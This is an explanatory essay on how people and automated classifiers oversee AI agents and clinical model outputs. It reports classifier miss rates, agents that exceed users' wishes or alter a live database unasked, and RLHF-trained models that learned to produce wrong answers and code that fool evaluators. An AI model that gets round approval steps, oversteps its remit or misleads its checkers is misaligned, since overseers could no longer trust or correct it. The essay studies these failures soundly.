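Companies have therefore added automatic reviewers for requests that a sandbox or a simple rule can't settle. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called Auto-review sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent. OpenAI separates the roles because it optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to get around obstacles, including approval steps. By OpenAI's figures, sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and the second agent approves around 99% of the actions it checks. Like the human approval rates, this rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

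Anthropic has published error rates for its equivalent, auto mode. In auto mode, Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check, since version control can reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier that can block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the user decides.

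| Anthropic's test | Actions | Error rate, first pass only | Error rate, both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff's agents, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's wishes, wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the missed hazards. That trade-off suits a tool that people would switch off if it raised too many false alarms. An organisation doing safety-critical work might prefer to show a person everything the first pass flags. At these rates, that would mean about 17 prompts in a session of 200 ordinary actions instead of about one. The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

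### Asking according to what can be undone

Zhong and colleagues propose a different way to save attention: making more actions reversible. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files intact until the user accepts the changes. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and undo it. Because reading a secret is irreversible, YoloFS asks for permission before any command opens a protected file, regardless of the command's name.

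If YoloFS covered the shared drive in the earlier example, it would look to the agent as if the script had worked, but the measurements would still exist. The final review would list the deleted files by name, and the developer could judge that list far more easily than the command "python3 reset.py". She would still lose the files if she accepted the list without reading it.

In a test of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, and YoloFS held the changes until the user decided. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions for the user.

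A developer can apply the same reasoning without a special filesystem:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | When to ask the person |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in the project | Yes, with version control | At the end, with all the changes together |
| Delete files outside the project | Only if a copy exists | At the end if there is a copy, otherwise before |
| Open a file of passwords | No | Before |
| Change a live customer database | Often not | Before, naming the database and the records affected |

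Under the referral rule, keeping a copy reduces the loss from a mistake, so fewer actions are worth reviewing in advance. But YoloFS can hold back only changes to files. It can't recall an email or restore a database on another company's server.

### Attention saved or people removed?

Supporters of automatic screening say it frees people to concentrate on the decisions that matter. Critics reply that it removes people from situations the screen's designers didn't foresee.

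Anthropic's experiment favours the supporters. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Many developers also don't review actions at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. People do seem to engage when they have something substantial to judge. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a rejected plan may be unwelcome rather than dangerous.

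Anthropic's records from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. A model graded the sessions, and the figures cover only flagged ones.

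On the other side, Wang, Li and Tian argue that a request like "fix this bug" omits facts about the user's circumstances and wishes that no model can supply without being told. Anthropic's analysis of auto mode's errors supports them. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history, and the user would have known whether they had. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

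The experiment can't settle this objection, because the commands it used were clearly dangerous. The script that deletes a year's measurements looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the link. A fairer test would plant commands that are dangerous only because of some fact the developer knows about her own project.

She may well miss them, though. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so they were less likely to refuse a dangerous command when auto mode had also missed it. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who could write their own rules in advance set most of them to "ask". Those rules blocked less overreach than either approving each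 action or leaving the review to a model, and participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

Wang, Li and Tian also point out that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions, and they take this as a sign that companies had learned to trust people more. That argument is already out of date. Claude Code's auto mode makes such a check, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default for individual and team plans.

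Experienced users still seem to supervise software agents, but in a different way. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. According to the study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing a default they disliked. These users rely on stopping the agent instead of approving each action first, which cannot prevent a deletion that finishes before anyone has read the command.

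OpenAI and Anthropic both still involve a person in some decisions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's own developers must use Codex inside a sandbox, and that access to unfamiliar internet domains requires approval. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, but a developer may not know in advance that the agent will touch one. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried, on its own initiative, to alter the structure of a live database. A rule requiring approval for every action on listed databases would catch this without relying on a classifier, provided someone had listed that database.

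## Whether expert review makes the result safer

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, although each of them could have refused it. For expert review to make the result safer, five things have to be true:

1. The model makes errors that matter.
2. The reviewer can recognise those errors.
3. She has the time and attention to do so.
4. She has the authority to act on what she finds, and she uses it.
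5. Her corrections don't introduce worse errors.

Small shortfalls at each step of an expert's review multiply. If a pharmacist can recognise 80% of a model's dangerous answers, gives 80% of answers proper attention and acts on 80% of the problems she spots, she stops only about half of the dangerous answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

The first premise is true of every current model, but the model's error rate also determines how demanding the fifth one is. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Then:

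error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct outputs she spoils. If she corrects half of all errors and the model is wrong 10% of the time, she helps as long as she spoils fewer than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. If the model is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. The reviewer therefore has to be more careful as the model improves. The formula counts every error equally, so a hospital should also weight each error by the harm it does.

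### Measuring what the reviewer adds

The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that she stops. A correct override replaces a wrong output with a right one, and an incorrect override does the reverse. Many changes, such as rewording a greeting, do neither.

Composite performance is the quality of the final result that the model and reviewer produce together. A fair test compares it with the performance of each working alone. The model is useful if the pair does better than the reviewer alone, but the reviewer improves the result only if the pair also does better than the model alone.

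Organisations more often report how frequently reviewers approve or agree with the model's output. Suppose a clinic's model drafts 10,000 medication instructions, 50 of which contain a serious error, and two pharmacists each review all 10,000.

| | First pharmacist | Second pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved unchanged | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Serious errors corrected | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound drafts changed | 190 | 155 |
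| Sound drafts made dangerous | 4 | 0 |
| Dangerous instructions that reach patients | 44 | 5 |

Both pharmacists agree with the model 98% of the time. The first misses 80% of the serious errors and adds four of her own, so patients are hardly safer than with no review. The second removes 90% of the danger. A clinic that records only approvals can't tell the two apart. A pharmacist who approved everything without reading it would have 100% agreement, higher than the 99.5% of a perfect reviewer. The 91% agreement rate in Utah's prescription pilot has the same limitation.

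Counting experts' edits doesn't show whether their review made the result safer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. Researchers commonly measure editing by edit distance, the amount of text that changed. A doctor who shortens every message may still leave the wrong dose in one.

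Judging expert review by patient outcomes is slow. According to *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, confirmed diagnoses typically arrive days to weeks after the system's output, and later outcomes can take months. If serious errors are rare, a hospital could wait years to see enough of them to judge its reviewers.

### Planting errors on purpose

A quicker method is to plant errors. Experts take sound drafts, insert mistakes like those the model makes, and mix the altered drafts into a reviewer's ordinary work at a low rate. Unaltered drafts in the same batch show how often she raises a false alarm. A second check, which she doesn't know about, stops any planted error she approves from reaching a patient.

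The test also yields an estimate of how many real errors there were:

real errors ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors and 15 real ones in the same month, about 30 drafts contained real errors and about 15 of those got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, so between about 8 and 28 could have got through. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Software engineers have long used the same method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

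### Physicians who received wrong advice

The second premise does poorly in such tests. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

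Physicians given the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the unaltered ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the altered group and 90.5% in the unaltered group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors did not affect those cases, physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, down from about 90%. This is a strong example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny or to miss what it fails to flag. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

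The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it doesn't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy below it. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

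In those experiments, the professionals made diagnoses with a model's help. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to a reviewer's usual job. They asked primary care physicians to check AI-written replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

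However, agreement with a wrong suggestion is not always automation bias, because doctors can make the same error without seeing the suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant based on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions, and 38.8% of the time if it ran unseen in the background.

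Seeing the suggestion might explain the 17-point difference, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The rest consists of mistakes that both doctors and the assistant make, at least on the difficult cases in this study. Even an alert reviewer can't be expected to catch those, and hiding the model's answer from her wouldn't help. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, though the data are public.

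*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In the trial it describes, specialists saw patients who had first talked to a chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues whose patients hadn't used it, so the specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if they had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded if it had made a dangerous mistake.

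### Time, attention and authority

More time would help some reviewers, but wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. They also knew they were in a study and had only six cases to read. A reviewer near the end of a long shift, or at her fiftieth permission prompt, will probably do worse.

Trials like this one may also overestimate how attentive reviewers are in practice, because half of the recommendations contained errors. Experiments on searching images for rare targets have shown that people are worse at spotting things they seldom encounter. A reviewer who sees one dangerous draft in 1,000 has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

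The fourth premise is the least tested. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) found 13 reports of systems that met its criteria for agentic AI. Only two of the reports evaluated nurses working with such a system in live care, and none evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. Some reviewers lack powers they need. For example, the physicians who oversaw g-AMIE lacked such powers in urgent cases.

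### Does the pair beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), where g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

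The effect of pairing people with an AI depended largely on which was better at the task alone. When the people were better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. For recognising birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task overall are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

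That is a problem for a hospital that buys a model because it outperforms the hospital's doctors and then asks those doctors to check it. In over 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as most oversight rules would require.

The analysis is a limited guide to generative models. About 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and the experiments were published too early for many to have used current language models. Only about 10% come from tasks in which people created something, such as text or an image. In those tasks, the pair did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = 0.19), but the gain could be due to chance. The baseline is also slightly too high because it is the better of two noisy scores.

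The results are also averages, so they don't show whether a reviewer who finds needless fault with good outputs also stops the rare output that would kill someone.

### Physicians with and without a language model

Several randomised trials have tested physicians with generative models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians written cases and let half use GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused those cases with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used difficult kidney cases and counted how often the right diagnosis was among the top three.

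| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In every row, physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone, although the gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues also found that doctors did better with the assistant than without it. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, but consultations with it took about 11% longer.

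These results don't justify removing physicians, because the written cases already contained the patient's history, examination findings and test results, and a model can't examine a patient. Such cases may also be unusually easy for language models, whose training data include many similar texts. The most encouraging result for safety comes from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model mainly reduced the number of very low scores. A low score on a written case doesn't show that a patient would be injured, but it is more closely related to injury than a low average is.

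The evidence for the fifth premise is mixed. Physicians in the group that answered first could revise their answers after reading the model's. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point out of four. In the nephrology trial, physicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the model's. But these physicians were revising their own answers with a model's help, and physicians who edited g-AMIE's drafts made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it.

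### What older prediction tools add

The best evidence that people and AI can improve a safety outcome together comes from older tools that detect one kind of thing in an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which suggest an earlier miss, were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

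These tools make the reviewer's job unusually easy because the software points to a spot that a trained person can look at. *Cognitive reshaping* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, and a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning is much harder to check than a highlighted spot. The screening results therefore don't show that a physician can reliably review a drafted treatment plan. Sánchez also concludes that AI hasn't improved open-ended diagnosis, but bases this only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the two later trials in the table suggest that it has.

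Older tools can mislead experts too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from electrical recordings of the heart. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

In a paper for *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo of Ohio State University, with a colleague, studied how AI tools affect nurses' assessments of patients. According to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases with three AI tools. These were prediction tools for recognising patients in imminent danger, not generative models. Accurate recommendations improved participants' performance and misleading ones degraded it. Explanations didn't consistently make up for bad recommendations.

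The researchers propose two minimum requirements for using AI in safety-critical work. People and AI should be tested together, and the tests should include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. The second requirement is easy to neglect because a rise in average accuracy can hide harm. Suppose nurses alone are right 80% of the time. Good advice raises this to 90%, bad advice lowers it to 40%, and 5% of the advice is bad. Average accuracy rises to 87.5%, but in the cases with bad advice the nurses are wrong three times as often as before. If those cases are the emergencies, the hospital has become more dangerous.

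### Remedies and their results

One possible remedy is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the model's. Everett and colleagues compared this with showing the model's answer first. Overall scores were three points higher when the model's answer came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9 points higher with the model first. These results don't favour having experts answer first, but the trial wasn't designed to test whether doing so keeps them from following the model's mistakes. The researchers planted no errors, and a physician who follows a model that is usually right will usually score well.

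When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat, and the model unexpectedly tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times, compared with once in 29 matching cases where the model answered first. This influence makes the model's list less useful as a second opinion, so software should hide the physician's answer until the model has finished.

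In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted a serious mistake in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

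This is the best result so far for a remedy against planted errors in a language model's advice, but it needs repeating with errors that models make by themselves. Three other models may recognise planted errors more easily than a misconception they all share, and a green light on a shared misconception would make a physician more confident in it. The physicians also received both cues together, so we can't tell whether the benchmark figure had any effect.

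Other popular remedies have less support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. Training is not enough either. ChatGPT-4o's altered advice misled the physicians even though they had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Assigning people and AI separate parts of a task in advance might work better, but only three of the 106 experiments tried it, and their small average gain could be due to chance.

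### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, as well as many medical devices. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. They must enable the people in charge to:

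- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

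The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) describes a likely example, a Romanian hospital's program that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts nurses when someone may be deteriorating. The hospital already treats it as high-risk under its own rules.

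Article 14 covers the reviewer's understanding and powers fairly well, but it doesn't limit her workload or specify how many errors she must catch. One could argue that oversight isn't "effective" unless someone has shown that it works. But a provider could also read the article as a list of features, and satisfy it with a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. The trial in Pakistan suggests that knowing about automation bias gives limited protection against it.

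### When is an overseer effective?

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to say what the word "effective" should mean. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- She has enough causal power over the system and its effects.
- She has suitable epistemic access, meaning that she can know the relevant facts about the situation.
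- She has self-control, so that she can act on her own judgement.
- Her intentions fit her role.

A physician who can edit a message but not call an ambulance may lack causal power in an emergency. A physician who renews a diuretic without a blood test lacks epistemic access, meaning the information needed to judge whether the renewal is safe. Exhaustion can undermine a reviewer's self-control. A developer who mostly wants his agent to finish the task has intentions that don't fit the role of a safety reviewer.

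Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to the conditions for moral responsibility. If so, a company can't fairly blame a reviewer for missing a hazard when it withheld the records she needed to spot it. They also discuss how the system's design, the overseer's characteristics and the working environment can help or hinder oversight.

The four conditions are more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for predicting how well one will work, because power, access and self-control come in degrees and the account sets no threshold for any of them. A well-informed and well-meaning expert can also make a good output worse, and none of the four conditions directly covers this.

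### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect, since the evidence suggests they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when they shouldn't. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend, point to the person who has the final say, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

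Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead.

The trials offer only limited support for the reply that experts may do better with generative models that present reasons they can examine than with older tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which provided most of Green's evidence. Physicians do better with a language model than without one, which shows that the model helps the physician. But a mandate depends on the physician correcting the model, and the planted-error trials mostly support Green on whether physicians do this.

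Another reply is that people do more than catch errors. A patient can explain her circumstances to a physician and ask for a different decision, and a physician can order a missing blood test. These are good reasons to keep a person involved even if that person rarely catches mistakes. Green could accept these reasons and still object when an agency presents that person as a safety check.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that individual overseers are fallible but thinks institutions can compensate. Democracies surround officials with rules that limit and expose their mistakes, rather than relying on them to be wise and honest, and he argues for designing oversight of AI on the same principle. His position is closer to Green's than to a simple defence of mandates, since he and Green both want someone to check the overseers.

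The strongest practical objection to Green is that demanding evidence first can leave people with something worse in the meantime. Utah's officials made this point about adults without a primary care provider. The objection is weaker when the evidence is easy to gather. A planted-error test needs only a few dozen altered cases and some of the reviewers' time, and it can take place before any patient depends on the result.

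## Helping experts judge work they cannot check alone

The physicians in the planted-error trials read short cases and could in principle have spotted every mistake. Some outputs are much harder to check. Suppose a model writes a 60-page safety analysis for a chemical plant, citing 200 documents, and an engineer has one afternoon to review it. She can check a few pages properly and will judge the rest by whether it looks competent. She will then approve an analysis that looks competent, and if her verdict is used for training, the model will learn to write analyses that look competent. Developers have mostly responded by giving experts another model to help them.

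### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make errors harder for people to catch. They trained small open models with RLHF and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which.

Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's work on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for that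 task and once with one built from chatbot users' general preferences.

| Task | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

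After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tend to write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

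### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and tried to repeat one of them. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. In most examples, then, neither the model nor the reward model could work out the right answer, so training could improve only the model's argument.

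They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original study. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not reappear. The original result therefore seems to depend also on other details of the set-up.

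The replication covers only one of the three set-ups, and nobody repeated the human evaluations. The programming task had milder problems of the same kind. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, and this limit may itself have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argue that many developers cut text this way, and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people can't check long documents in the time they have. The original paper didn't mention either choice.

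The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. But the reply fits the engineer's situation fairly well, since she can't read 200 documents in an afternoon. The study is still evidence that training a model on judgments from people who lack the information they need can produce errors that people miss. The replication suggests that giving them this information can reverse the result, and the various aids for experts are meant to provide it.

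### What each aid leaves to the expert

A critic model reads the analysis and lists problems, such as a safety valve calculation that assumes the tank holds water when it holds a solvent. The engineer can go straight to that page. She still has to decide whether each problem is real and serious, and she may feel reassured about the pages the list doesn't mention.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early test of using model-written critiques to help people evaluate work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless".

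However, the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones. Adding people seems to have reduced false alarms but not missed hazards. Training the critic with RLHF also creates a risk, because it may reward critiques that merely sound right.

Another aid is to divide the work into parts that the engineer can check one at a time, such as the volume of the tank and the formula for the valve. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes iterated distillation and amplification, a training method built on this idea. A person splits a hard task into subtasks for weak models, the developer trains those models on the combined results, and the person uses the improved models for harder tasks.

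The engineer still has to judge whether the list of parts is complete and whether the parts fit together. The valve may be adequate in a fire and the cooling adequate in normal operation, but the list may omit a fire that disables the cooling. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of parts. If she judges each of 50 parts correctly 99% of the time, she gets all 50 right only about 61% of the time.

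*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for the expert's own mistakes. It requires upper limits, set for each application, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the expert carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 10% and 5%, one check lets a false claim through at most 15% of the time. Repeating the check may not help much, because an expert who misunderstands it once will probably misunderstand it again.

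Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. One model might argue that the valve is large enough and the other that it is too small. If the developer also uses the verdict for training, the winner gets the reward. The method assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, because the opponent can expose errors. The engineer then has to judge only the points in dispute. But a more persuasive debater may win with a false claim, and an error that both models make may never come up. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sets out to test four possible weaknesses in human judges: anchoring on a figure or claim, deference to jargon, failure to notice fallacies, and a preference for longer arguments.

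A model can attach evidence to each claim, such as a quotation and a link to the source. The engineer then judges whether the source is reliable and whether the quotation supports the claim. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but it can still mislead. Some of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study came with real passages picked to support them.

### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know the right answers to test an aid, so they can't test it on work that nobody can check. Sandwiching instead uses questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, with the model's ability somewhere in between. Researchers give the aid to the non-experts and grade them against the experts' answers. If the aid brings the non-experts close to the experts' level, it may also help experts with work beyond their own ability.

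Bowman and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind in 2022, in which people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model alone, but it no longer improves on the model once the model knows everything the person knows. The worse results in longer conversations could also be because people talked longer about harder questions.

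For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. They knew that the model was usually right, and its initial answers were right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% by themselves and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answers.

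Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but they were less willing to follow it in general and did not clearly do better overall. Their stated confidence was also a less reliable sign of whether they were right.

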